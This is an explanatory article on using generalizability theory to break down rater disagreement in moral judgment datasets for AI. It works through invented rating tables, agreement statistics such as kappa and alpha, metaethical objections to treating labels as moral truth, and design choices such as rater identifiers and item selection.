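# Decomposing disagreement in moral judgment datasets used to train and evaluate AI

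## Moral judgment datasets and the basics of generalizability theory

A moral judgment dataset pairs short descriptions of conduct with people's verdicts on them. Developers use these datasets to train AI systems to predict human moral judgments, and to test how well finished systems do so. The people giving verdicts often disagree. One person may be stricter than another about everything, or may object to a particular act that others accept. The wording of a scenario, the country a person lives in, and inconsistency in a person's own judgments can also affect the verdicts. Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement statistics that grew out of educational testing in the 1960s. Analysts use it to estimate how much each of these sources adds to the variation in a set of ratings, and then to predict how reliable a different set would be.

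Here, an item is a single scenario, action or sentence that people judge morally. A rater is a person who judges items, usually called an "annotator" in machine learning papers.

### From three judgments to one label

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. In one, a man sees someone running for the elevator and presses the button that closes the doors, and the task is to pick the character trait he displays. The same scene could just as well be used to ask whether he acted wrongly. Suppose three raters answer that question, and two say yes and one says no. The dataset builder takes the majority answer and labels the item "wrong". If a model answers "not wrong" during training, it is adjusted toward "wrong". If it gives that answer in a test, it is marked incorrect, and its accuracy is the share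 of items it gets right.

Real projects vary the procedure. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted scenarios that nearly everyone would judge alike. For example, it is usually acceptable to take a penny off the street but not the cash from a wallet lying there. Paid online workers wrote the short scenarios, other workers relabeled them, and the team discarded scenarios with low agreement. For longer scenarios, the team used posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. It kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) later collected new judgments on 500 ETHICS items, three per item from a pool of five raters. They compared models with the majority label but declined to treat that label as moral ground truth. The best models matched it on 88 to 89% of items.

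Majority voting discards much of the information in raters' judgments. A label backed by two of three raters looks the same as one backed by all three. The label doesn't show who dissented, so we can't tell whether that rater objects to everything or only to this item. It also omits degree, since "a bit rude" and "shameful" both become "wrong", and it omits the raters' reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked raters which moral principles lay behind a verdict of "wrong" on everyday items. They measured the overlap between two raters as the number of principles both picked divided by the number either picked. The average overlap was 0.42, although the raters' labels matched 88% of the time across the whole dataset.

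The loss also occurs outside exotic dilemmas. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), which has about 2,200 image-action pairs, raters diverged on about half the situations. The dataset in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) has three raters per question. All three agreed on whether an action breaks a moral rule for 83% of labels in the low-ambiguity scenarios and 70% in the high-ambiguity ones. So even in the low-ambiguity scenarios, about one label in six had at least one rater who disagreed with the others or answered "unsure".

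Dataset builders handle disagreement in different ways. The main ETHICS test excludes contested items, which partly explains the high agreement on the items that remain. The image dataset has separate sets for high-agreement and medium-agreement situations. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps every individual judgment on 22,451 Reddit dilemmas, whereas earlier work usually reduced each post to the majority opinion or the most upvoted comment. Whether a dissenting judgment is an error depends on what the labels are meant to measure, and researchers can't examine this question if a file contains only the winning labels.

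### What an agreement figure leaves out

Dataset papers usually deal with disagreement by reporting one number. Percent agreement is the share of pairs of judgments on the same item that match. Cohen's kappa rescales the percent agreement between two raters so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, and 1 is perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa does much the same for three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected if the same judgments were assigned to items at random. It also works with missing judgments and numerical scales.

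How high agreement appears depends on the statistic used. Three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026). Pairs of annotators chose the same action about two-thirds of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32 to 0.36 for the two decision questions. When the same annotators judged whether the action would benefit the person described, kappa was 0.92. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for the low figures, since the same three people read the same texts. But a kappa of 0.32 is compatible with one annotator being generally severe, all three holding firm and opposing views, or none of them being sure.

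An invented example makes the trouble concrete. Three raters score four everyday acts from 0 (nothing wrong with it) to 10 (extremely wrong).

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a penny found on the street | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Keeping extra change a cashier handed over by mistake | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Closing the elevator doors on someone running for them | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
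| Taking the cash from a wallet found on the street | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| **Rater mean** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

If a score of 5 or more counts as a vote for "wrong", the penny gets no votes, the change gets one, the elevator gets two and the wallet gets three. The majority labels are "not wrong" for the first two acts and "wrong" for the last two. Percent agreement is 67%, Fleiss' kappa is 0.33, and alpha on the original scores is 0.66.

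Now suppose that another panel scored the same four acts like this:

| Item | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Rater 6 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penny | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra change | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Elevator | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Wallet | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **Rater mean** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two panels have the same item means, majority labels, percent agreement, Fleiss' kappa and alpha, but their raters disagree in different ways. In the original panel, Rater 3 scores acts two points higher than Rater 1 on average, and part of the spread comes from this difference in strictness. In the new panel, all raters are equally strict and disagree only about which acts are worse. Subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores would therefore remove 40% of the squared disagreement within items in the original panel and none in the new one.

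Agreement figures also depend heavily on which items are in the set. Removing the penny and the wallet from the original table lowers percent agreement from 67% to 33% and Fleiss' kappa from 0.33 to −0.33, though no rater has changed a score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect with a related statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient for yes-or-no scores. In a simulation of a scorer that erred on 4.72% of its verdicts, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 when Zhu varied only the spread of the material being scored. A moral dataset with items as different as murder and gardening will therefore show good agreement among almost any raters.

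### From one error term to several

In classical test theory, the older approach to reliability, every observed score is a true score plus a single error term. That term includes anything that made two measurements differ, such as a harsh marker, an odd question or a bad morning. The tools for splitting it up came from analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s. Cyril Burt, Cyril Hoyt, Robert Ebel and E. F. Lindquist, among others, had brought such ideas into testing by the mid-1950s. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, say that generalizability theory is about sixty years old but allow that its history could be traced back to the 1920s.

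Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser worked out the essentials of generalizability theory in technical reports in 1960 and 1961, then turned these into three journal articles, each with a different first author. The 1963 article is subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". In 1972 the three and Harinder Nanda published *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which most researchers treat as the starting point. Robert Brennan has since written much of the standard exposition. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003), Brennan grants that the theory is in some sense analysis of variance applied to measurement, but considers that description more misleading than helpful. Ordinary analysis of variance is mostly used to test hypotheses, whereas investigators using generalizability theory skip the tests and focus on how large each source of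 variation is and what they want the scores to stand for.

That second interest has its own vocabulary. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the wording or the occasion. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. The universe of generalization is the full set of raters, wordings, countries and occasions to which a result is meant to apply, and an item's average over that universe is its universe score. The investigator has to choose the universe, because the data don't determine it. In Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, one investigator accepts college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters of essays, while another might want high school teachers. Either choice is legitimate if it is stated. Moral datasets often leave it unstated. About 100 people labeled the data for *Evaluating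 the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, 90% of them in the United States and the rest in other English-speaking countries. Their answers can support a claim about what such people think, but they are weak evidence for a claim about human morality.

A facet is random when its conditions represent a larger set, and fixed when they are the whole set of interest. Brennan's module gives an example in which students write on three essay prompts and two raters score each essay. If the prompts are a sample of many possible prompts, the reliability of the students' averages is 0.74. If these three prompts are the only ones of interest, it is 0.88. The scores are the same in both cases, but an investigator who treats the prompts as fixed can't infer anything about other prompts. A panel of three ethicists could be a fixed facet if the dataset is only meant to record what those three think. Crowdworkers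 are usually a random facet, though in practice nobody draws them at random from an infinite population, as the mathematics assumes. Brennan concedes that this assumption is seldom literally true but defends it as a useful idealization.

Designs can be crossed or nested. In a crossed design every rater judges every item, as in the tables above. In a nested design each group of raters sees only its own items, or each rater belongs to one country. Nesting is hard to avoid in a dataset of 100,000 items, but it has a drawback, which the worked example below quantifies. A more serious problem arises when a study includes only one condition of a facet, such as a single wording, because the facet's effect is then mixed up with others and no analysis can estimate it. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, follows Brennan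 in calling this "the problem of one".

An analysis using generalizability theory has two stages. In a G study (G for generalizability), researchers collect ratings and estimate how much of the total variation comes from each source, which is called that source's variance component. In a D study (D for decision), they use those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs, such as ones with more raters or fewer wordings.

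### The one-facet model

With items as the object and raters as the only facet, the model is a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + remainder

The item effect is the item's mean minus the overall mean, and the rater effect is the rater's mean minus the overall mean. The remainder is what is left of a rating after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. For example, Rater 3 gave the elevator scene a 9. The overall mean is 5, and the item and rater effects are each 1, which predicts a 7, so the remainder is 2. Rater 3 judged closing the doors more harshly than the scene's average rating and the rater's general strictness would predict.

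Each effect has a variance, and the three variances add up to the variance of a single rating:

σ²(rating) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(remainder)

Analysts can estimate the variance components with a few lines of arithmetic, starting from mean squares, which are sums of squared effects divided by the number of values free to vary.

- Items: the effects are −3, −1, 1 and 3, whose squares sum to 20. Each applies to three ratings, so the total is 60, and dividing by 3 (four items minus one) gives 20.
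- Raters: the effects are −1, 0 and 1, whose squares sum to 2. Each applies to four ratings, so the total is 8, and dividing by 2 gives 4.
- Remainder: the remainders are 0 for the penny and the wallet, 1, 1 and −2 for the change, and −1, −1 and 2 for the elevator. Their squares sum to 12, and dividing by 6 (three times two) gives 2.

The mean square for items overstates the item variance, because item means would vary a little even if all acts were equally bad. Each mean averages only three ratings, and each rating has its own remainder. In expectation, the item mean square equals the remainder variance plus three times the item variance, so the item component is (20 − 2)/3 = 6. By the same reasoning, the rater component is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The remainder component is 2.

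| Source | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 6.0 | 70.6% |
| Raters | 0.5 | 5.9% |
| Remainder | 2.0 | 23.5% |

For the panel of Raters 4, 5 and 6, the same steps give 5.6 for items and 3.3 for the remainder. The estimated rater component is −0.8, although a variance cannot be negative. Negative estimates arise from sampling error when the true value is small, and the usual convention, as the NCME module explains, is to set them to zero. The decomposition thus shows a difference between the two panels that percent agreement, Fleiss' kappa and alpha could not detect.

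If the design had been nested, with a different trio of raters for each act, strictness and the remainder would have been combined into a single component of 2.5. Nobody could then have distinguished a panel that happened to be harsh from one that found that act especially bad. Even in the crossed table, each rater judged each act only once, so the remainder of 2 includes both lasting differences of opinion about particular acts and the variation that would appear if the same person answered again next week. Separating these requires repeated judgments, and adding further facets such as wording requires a longer version of the same calculation.

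Three raters and four items are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but too few for reliable estimates. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, estimates one variance component from only three conditions of a facet as 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

A small D study completes the example by calculating the generalizability coefficient, which is the item variance divided by the sum of the item variance and the error that remains after averaging across raters. For a single rater it is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. For the average of three raters, the error falls to 2/3 and the coefficient rises to 0.90. The coefficient excludes the rater variance because a rater who judges every item with the same strictness does not change the order of the items. Where the absolute level matters, for example because a score above 5 triggers a refusal,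 strictness also counts as error. The coefficient that includes it, the index of dependability, is 0.88 for three raters. Both coefficients share a weakness with kappa and alpha, which is that they rise when the items vary more widely. Brennan advises reporting the error variances alongside them.

### People as a source of error

In educational testing, the object of measurement is normally a person. The examiner wants to know who writes well, and tasks and markers are sources of error. In a moral judgment dataset, the items are usually the object and the people who judge them are a facet, so the dataset builder averages away the variation among people that an examiner tries to preserve.

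The theory allows this. Brennan notes in both works that the objects need not be persons, and mentions evaluation studies in which the objects are whole school classes. Jean Cardinet, Yvan Tourneur and Linda Allal argued in a 1976 article on "the symmetry of generalizability theory" that any facet can be the object. The mathematics stays the same, but the conclusion about the data can change completely. Suppose a psychologist wanted to use the original table to find out which raters are strict. The rater variance of 0.5 is now the signal, the remainder of 2 is divided by the four items, and the coefficient is 0.5/(0.5 + 2/4) = 0.50. The same twelve numbers give a coefficient of 0.90 for telling acts apart but 0.50 for telling people apart. A report that a moral dataset "has a reliability of 0.9" is therefore incomplete unless it names the object.

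Researchers now apply the theory to language models that act as raters, often called "LLM judges". The facets are typically the prompt wording, the model, and the run, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Checking runs alone can hide variation across prompts and models. In the simulated ratings in Kishore's tutorial, repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly, with alpha between 0.91 and 0.94, but the coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as equally legitimate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed real verdicts from three judge models on 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, and disagreement between judges about particular items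 accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%, so in that setting adding a judge would have been a better use of the budget than rewording the instruction.

Replacing human raters with models does not necessarily make ratings more reliable. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the reliability coefficient with two tasks and two raters was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The object of measurement can also be the AI system under test, as in Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), where items and judges are both sources of error. Anand finds that when one judge scores answers on a rubric, adding items cannot raise reliability above a certain limit.

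*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to human labels, splitting their variance among items, annotators and the relations between them. According to the paper, assuming one correct answer per item is defensible when items account for most of the variance and ambiguity predicts the errors. If annotators and their interactions account for much of the variance, an approach that tracks which annotator gave each label is more appropriate.

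## Deciding what the labels are meant to measure

The original panel of three raters scored closing the elevator doors at 4, 5 and 9. A dataset builder who wants the verdict of the population these raters represent should record their average, 6. If Raters 1 and 2 live in one country and Rater 3 in another, a builder who wants the first country's verdict should record 4.5, and one who wants to predict Rater 3 should record 9. With a cutoff of 5, the act is labeled "wrong" for the population and for Rater 3 but "not wrong" for the first country, because each label measures the judgment of different people. A builder may also want to know whether closing the doors really is wrong, but no average of the scores can settle that by itself.

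### Four targets

A moral label can have any of four targets: the population verdict (the average or majority judgment that a whole defined population would give on an item), the verdict of a named group, the verdict of an individual, or what is in fact right. The choice of target determines which variance components count as signal and which as error.

Making that choice requires splitting the remainder of the one-facet model into lasting differences of opinion about particular items (the rater-by-item interaction) and a person's inconsistency when repeating the same judgment (occasion noise).

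| Target | Signal | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Population verdict | Items | Rater strictness, rater-by-item interaction, occasion noise |
| Verdict of a named group | Items as that group sees them | Differences among the group's members, occasion noise |
| Verdict of an individual | Items, that person's strictness, rater-by-item interaction | Occasion noise |
| What is in fact right | Undetermined without a further premise | Undetermined without a further premise |

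An annotator's strictness counts as error in a population or group verdict only when the absolute level of a score matters. A population verdict should reflect differences between groups in proportion to each group's size, but these differences distort it when the panel's mix of groups doesn't match the population's.

The original panel's variance components were 6 for items, 0.5 for raters and 2 for the remainder. A single rating has a dependability of 6/8.5, or 0.71, as a measure of the population verdict. It is more dependable as a measure of that rater's own verdict, because the rater's strictness is then part of what is being measured. Its dependability is 6.5/8.5, or 0.76, if the whole remainder is occasion noise, and 1 if none of it is.

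Labels can measure the views of a named group as small as the people who wrote a company's content policy. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of labeling prescriptive, because raters apply one written belief and set their own aside. Descriptive labeling asks raters for their own views. In the study, three groups of 20 annotators judged the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20 among annotators asked for their personal views, 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in a control group given only a short definition. People can therefore apply a rulebook consistently, but their consistency isn't evidence that they agree with it.

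High agreement achieved this way can also miss the concept. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of UCLA researchers who focused intensely on agreement when classifying television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Annotators also need time to learn guidelines. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralizing language, five annotators received the same instructions for 150 passages. Student assistants with a few months' experience marked 23 to 24% as moralizing, while the experts averaged 38%. The students' lower rate is error if the labels are meant to follow the project's definition, but the students may be more accurate than the experts if the labels are meant to capture what ordinary readers would call moralizing.

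Descriptive labeling has the problems of a survey, starting with whom it represents. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* draws on 684,360 comments, about 30 per dilemma, which is far more than most moral datasets have. But the commenters chose to join a Reddit forum for judging strangers, so their verdicts reflect a particular group. Recruiting raters from varied backgrounds doesn't fully solve this because, as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out, demographic variety doesn't guarantee varied moral attitudes.

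### Shared truth and individual truth

Some builders don't know in advance whether one answer per item makes sense. Robert Chew, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter propose a way to check in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, published in April 2026. Their starting point is a shared truth:

label = true value + item difficulty + rater tendency + situational noise

Item difficulty covers whatever makes an item hard for anyone, such as the ambiguity in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Rater tendency is a rater's persistent leaning or lack of expertise, and situational noise comes from temporary conditions such as fatigue. For categories such as "wrong" and "not wrong", the sum of these three determines the probability of a correct label.

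The individual-truth version gives each rater a separate true value for each item:

rater's own truth = shared interpretation + that rater's stable deviation on the item

The deviation corresponds to the rater-by-item interaction. Two people may firmly disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and on this version neither has made an error. Either may still mislabel the sentence when tired.

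In the shared-truth equation, true value and item difficulty are the same for every rater, so ratings alone cannot separate them. If everyone misjudges an act in the same direction, the scores look the same as if everyone had judged a different act correctly. The item component of 6 in the running example includes both true value and difficulty. Chew and colleagues therefore need an outside standard of correctness, and they try two.

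Their data come from VariErr, a dataset described in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Its task is natural language inference, not moral judgment. Raters decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, if newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, does it follow that they can cost as much as $5? Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it.

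Chew and colleagues fitted three models. The variances below are on a log-odds scale.

| Outcome modeled | Items | Labelers | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label departs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | Scoring method: 0.05 |
| Labeler later rejects own explanation | 0.00 | 1.41 | None |
| Judge accepts a labeler's explanation | 0.94 | 0.02 | Judge: 1.16; labeler–judge pair: 0.23 |

Errors cluster on particular items if the consensus defines the correct label, but on particular people if each person's later opinion defines it. The role of ambiguity also depends on this choice. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items, but the odds of rejecting one's own explanation were about a third lower. The ninefold figure partly follows from how Chew and colleagues define ambiguity, since they call an item ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one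 label for it.

A model of judges' acceptances can distinguish a shared truth from individual truths. Items should account for most of the variation in acceptance if the truth is shared, whereas labelers and labeler–judge pairs should account for most of it if truths are individual, because some people consistently accept each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to individual truth.

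The estimates don't fit either profile cleanly. Item variance is four times the pair variance, and the largest component is the judges' general leniency, which could differ even among people with the same truth in mind. In four of the 16 pairs, a person judges their own work, so ordinary self-approval could produce some of the pair variance. All the estimates for people are rough because there are only four annotators. The 0.05 for scoring method comes from comparing two ways of scoring the same annotation, so it doesn't measure occasion noise. Chew and colleagues treat the diagnostic as evidence rather than proof, because two annotators might agree through shared training or a shared shortcut.

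Moral datasets could use this design, in which every rater judges every item, gives reasons and later reviews everyone's reasons, but the numbers don't transfer to moral data. The review would also need different wording, because people can find an opponent's reasons sensible and still reject the verdict.

### Disagreement as information and as error

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that differences between annotators reflect the plurality of human values, and that preserving them is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They cite an analysis of two datasets of preferences between AI responses. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure annotation error. Where a system has to give one answer, they suggest following the practice of courts, which issue a binding ruling and record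 the dissents.

Researchers can test whether disagreement carries information, but whether to preserve it for its own sake is a value judgment. A company enforcing its own content policy could accept that its raters' dissent is sincere and still leave it out of the labels.

Xu and colleagues concede that sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and interface faults produce errors. Kraus and Kroll agree that tasks that draw on personal beliefs have no single correct label, but they deny that every response is therefore equally valid, since some disagreement always comes from inattention or vague guidelines. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found both errors and legitimate disagreement in the VariErr dataset. Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, but 37.6% of the items had at least one label that was no longer defended by any annotator who had chosen it. After those labels were removed,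 the items still averaged 1.5 acceptable labels each.

Errors are much harder to find without such a review. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, used two datasets whose creators had flagged 15% and 19% of raters as spammers, a label that covered several kinds of failed quality check. Common filters, which score raters on their pattern of answers, often removed honest dissenters instead. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers were indistinguishable from everyone else, and the recognizable ones tended to repeat a fixed answer. Testing consistency may therefore not reveal carelessness, because a rater who clicks "not wrong" every time is perfectly consistent, and an analyst could mistake those answers for a stable moral outlook.

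Models that look for group structure do somewhat better. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for separating spam from disagreement between groups. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. But the method overestimated disagreement where it was rare and underestimated it where it was common. Some items also had too few minority raters to distinguish group disagreement from spam.

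Even careful, stable disagreement may reflect how raters interpret an item rather than their moral values. *Interpretation modeling* (2023) asked readers to identify moral judgments implied by sentences. The readers unanimously found at least one judgment by the writer in only 14% of the sentences. When they found an implied character trait, they often disagreed about whether it was good (alpha 0.35). Raters may also interpret the elevator case differently. Rater 3 may picture a colleague on crutches and Rater 1 a stranger with plenty of time. They could share every moral principle and still differ by five points, and would probably do so again next week. The variance would appear in the rater-by-item interaction, where it looks just like a difference in values. It is signal for someone predicting Rater 3's verdicts but error for someone studying moral pluralism, who might remove it by describing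 the scene more fully.

### From judgments to moral correctness

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that survey data cannot show what is right. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose between outcomes of unavoidable car crashes. A self-driving car that matched the players' average choices would match their opinions, but that doesn't mean a car ought to behave that way. They also argue that an ethics benchmark needs moral facts to check answers against, and philosophers dispute whether there are any. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible and that researchers should instead talk about values and say whose they mean.

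The objection does not affect the variance components. Items account for 70.6% of the variance in the original panel's twelve judgments, whatever the truth about morality. But the objection does block the inference from "most people judge this wrong" to "this is wrong" unless a further premise links the two. Which premise would work depends on what moral claims are about.

Moral realists, as Sayre-McCord (2013) defines them in *Realism, Moral*, hold that people who make moral judgments purport to report facts, and that some of those reports are true. On this view, raters resemble witnesses, and their testimony can be good evidence if they are competent on the kind of item in question and don't share the same mistakes. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) comes close to stating this assumption when it says that human judgment is the best available proxy without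 a ground truth, and that people are mostly competent moral reasoners, particularly in clear cases. Their competence is more plausible for taking the cash from a wallet than for the elevator doors. Averaging cancels individual mistakes but not those shared by a whole population, so a survey of slaveholders on the morality of slavery could have produced an excellent generalizability coefficient and still been wrong.

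Other philosophers tie moral truth to attitudes or cultures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified relative to the standard of some person or group. If they are right, a named group's verdict bears directly on what is right by that group's standard, and LaCroix and Luccioni's choice between objective facts and no ground truth is too narrow. But inferring what is right from the verdict still requires assuming that the verdict reflects the group's standard. People misapply their own standards, and a quick answer given for pay may not express them. The gap between labels and moral truth is wider for philosophers who identify the right with what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of, since few crowdworkers are fully informed or impartial.

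In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix argues that researchers often measure facts about opinion and present them as facts about ethics. An anti-realist might reply that, because there are no moral facts, human opinion is the closest thing to a benchmark available. LaCroix grants this but calls it irrelevant to the objection.

The size of the components also can't show which of these philosophies is right. If the rater-by-item interaction is large, some raters may still be right and others wrong, and if it is small, all of them may still be wrong. Philosophers have used moral disagreement to argue both for and against realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* records. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, finds that some of the arguments against realism fail and that others challenge it without refuting it.

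Claims about AI systems often skip the premise that links the labels to what they are meant to measure. Researchers trained Delphi, a model that issues moral verdicts, on 1.75 million judgments, mostly from educated US crowdworkers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected to the narrow sample, particularly because presenting the model as a future source of moral judgment blurred the line between describing morality and prescribing it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) credits models with "substantial moral knowledge". Matching people's verdicts would not establish such knowledge, even if the verdicts were correct, because knowledge also seems to require suitable grounds. Machidon and colleagues compared the principles behind verdicts of "wrong" on everyday items and found an average overlap of 0.35 between a model and a human, against 0.69 between one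 leading model and another.

A builder can avoid relying on popular opinion by labeling items according to a moral theory, such as utilitarianism. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) distinguishes these benchmarks from those based on crowd judgments or descriptive psychology. The builder then needs experts who agree on what the theory implies. *Position* (2026) finds no shared dataset that records such agreement, so each benchmark constructs its own version of the theory. A model that scores well has applied that version correctly, but its answers may still be wrong if the theory is wrong.

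## Choosing scenarios and assigning raters to them

After deciding what the labels should measure, a dataset builder chooses the scenarios and assigns raters to them. The assignment determines which variance components an analyst can estimate. The size of those components, and therefore every agreement figure the project reports, depends on which scenarios were chosen. Both choices are hard to change once the ratings have been collected.

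### What a design must contain

If the raters' names are deleted from the two invented panels, so that each act has three anonymous scores, both panels yield an item component of 5.8 and a single error component of 2.5. The strict rater's effect in the original panel is counted as error, and an analyst can no longer tell the panels apart. A dataset builder can prevent this by storing a persistent identifier, a code that stays with one rater across all items and need not reveal who the rater is.

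Identifiers help only if raters overlap, meaning that the same people judge some of the same items. A fully nested design still merges raters' strictness with the other sources of disagreement. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) shows that partial overlap is enough to separate them.

The "problem of one" is more deceptive when each act has only one wording, because it then inflates the signal, which is how much the acts appear to differ. In *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, Brennan (2017) works through the equivalent case of an essay test with a single prompt, where some of the apparent difference between writers reflects how well each one handles that particular prompt. In a moral dataset, some of the apparent difference between acts may likewise come from the sentences that describe them.

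Suppose that 1 of the 6 points of item variance in the worked example came from the particular wordings, so that other phrasings would have raised the ratings of some acts and lowered those of others. With three raters, the analyst would report a coefficient of 6/(6 + 2/3), or 0.90. The correct coefficient for generalizing over wordings is 5/(5 + 1 + 2/3), or 0.75. Adding raters widens the gap, because the reported coefficient climbs toward 1 while the correct one can't exceed 5/6, or 0.83.

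Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the inflation either. Brennan describes organizations that call their essay scoring reliable because two raters' scores correlate highly on each of many prompts. Each correlation is inflated in the same way, so their average is too. The remedy is an additional study, possibly much smaller, in which the same writers answer at least two prompts.

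Builders should also distinguish the wording of the question from the wording of the scenario. The same question, such as "Is this wrong?" or "Is this acceptable?", can be asked about every scenario, so an analyst can separate its effect on how harsh raters are overall from its effect on how they rank the acts. A paraphrase of the elevator scene applies only to that scene, so the analyst can't separate the two effects. Kishore describes a design for language models that crosses responses, prompts and models and repeats every call several times, which lets an analyst separate nearly all the effects. Human raters remember what they answered a minute ago, so a builder has to spread repeats over time and can collect far fewer of them.

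If all the raters live in one country, the item component includes any way that country's view of each act differs from other countries' views. Separating out that difference requires several raters in each of several countries to judge the same items. With only one rater per country, the effect of the country can't be distinguished from the effect of the rater.

| Missing from the design | What merges | Likely misreading |
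|---|---|---|
| Persistent rater identifiers | Strictness, rater-by-item interaction, occasion noise | Differences in strictness look like quarrels about particular acts |
| Overlap between raters | Strictness, rater-by-item interaction, occasion noise | An act judged by a harsh trio looks worse than it would to others |
| Repeated judgments | Rater-by-item interaction, occasion noise | Firm dissent looks like carelessness, or the reverse |
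| A second wording | Item, item-by-wording interaction | Reliability looks too high |
| A second country | Item, item-by-country interaction | A local verdict looks universal |

### How the choice of items sets the agreement figure

Suppose the original three raters judge two more acts and keep their earlier scores. All three give 0 to holding the elevator for someone carrying boxes and 10 to setting fire to a neighbor's house. The table below compares these six acts with the original four and with the two contested acts alone.

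| Acts in the set | Pairs of votes that match | Item component | Remainder | Coefficient, one rater | Coefficient, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra change and elevator | 33% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Original four | 67% | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Original four plus two obvious acts | 78% | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The same people with the same opinions have a reliability of 0, 0.90 or 0.97, depending on which other acts they rate alongside the contested ones. Most of the rise from 0.90 to 0.97 comes from the wider spread of the items. If the remainder had stayed at 2, the coefficient for one rater would still have risen from 0.75 to 0.87. The rest comes from unanimity on the new acts, which lowers the average disagreement. A builder who has to label the elevator scene is no better off, because its scores are still 4, 5 and 9. Builders who include obvious items to catch inattentive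 raters should therefore leave those items out when calculating reliability.

Conversely, the coefficient can be low when the things being rated are too alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.60 for one safety-related score, the only one in its set below 0.80. The paper attributes the low value to nearly all the AI models under test scoring close to the maximum, not to disagreement among the raters.

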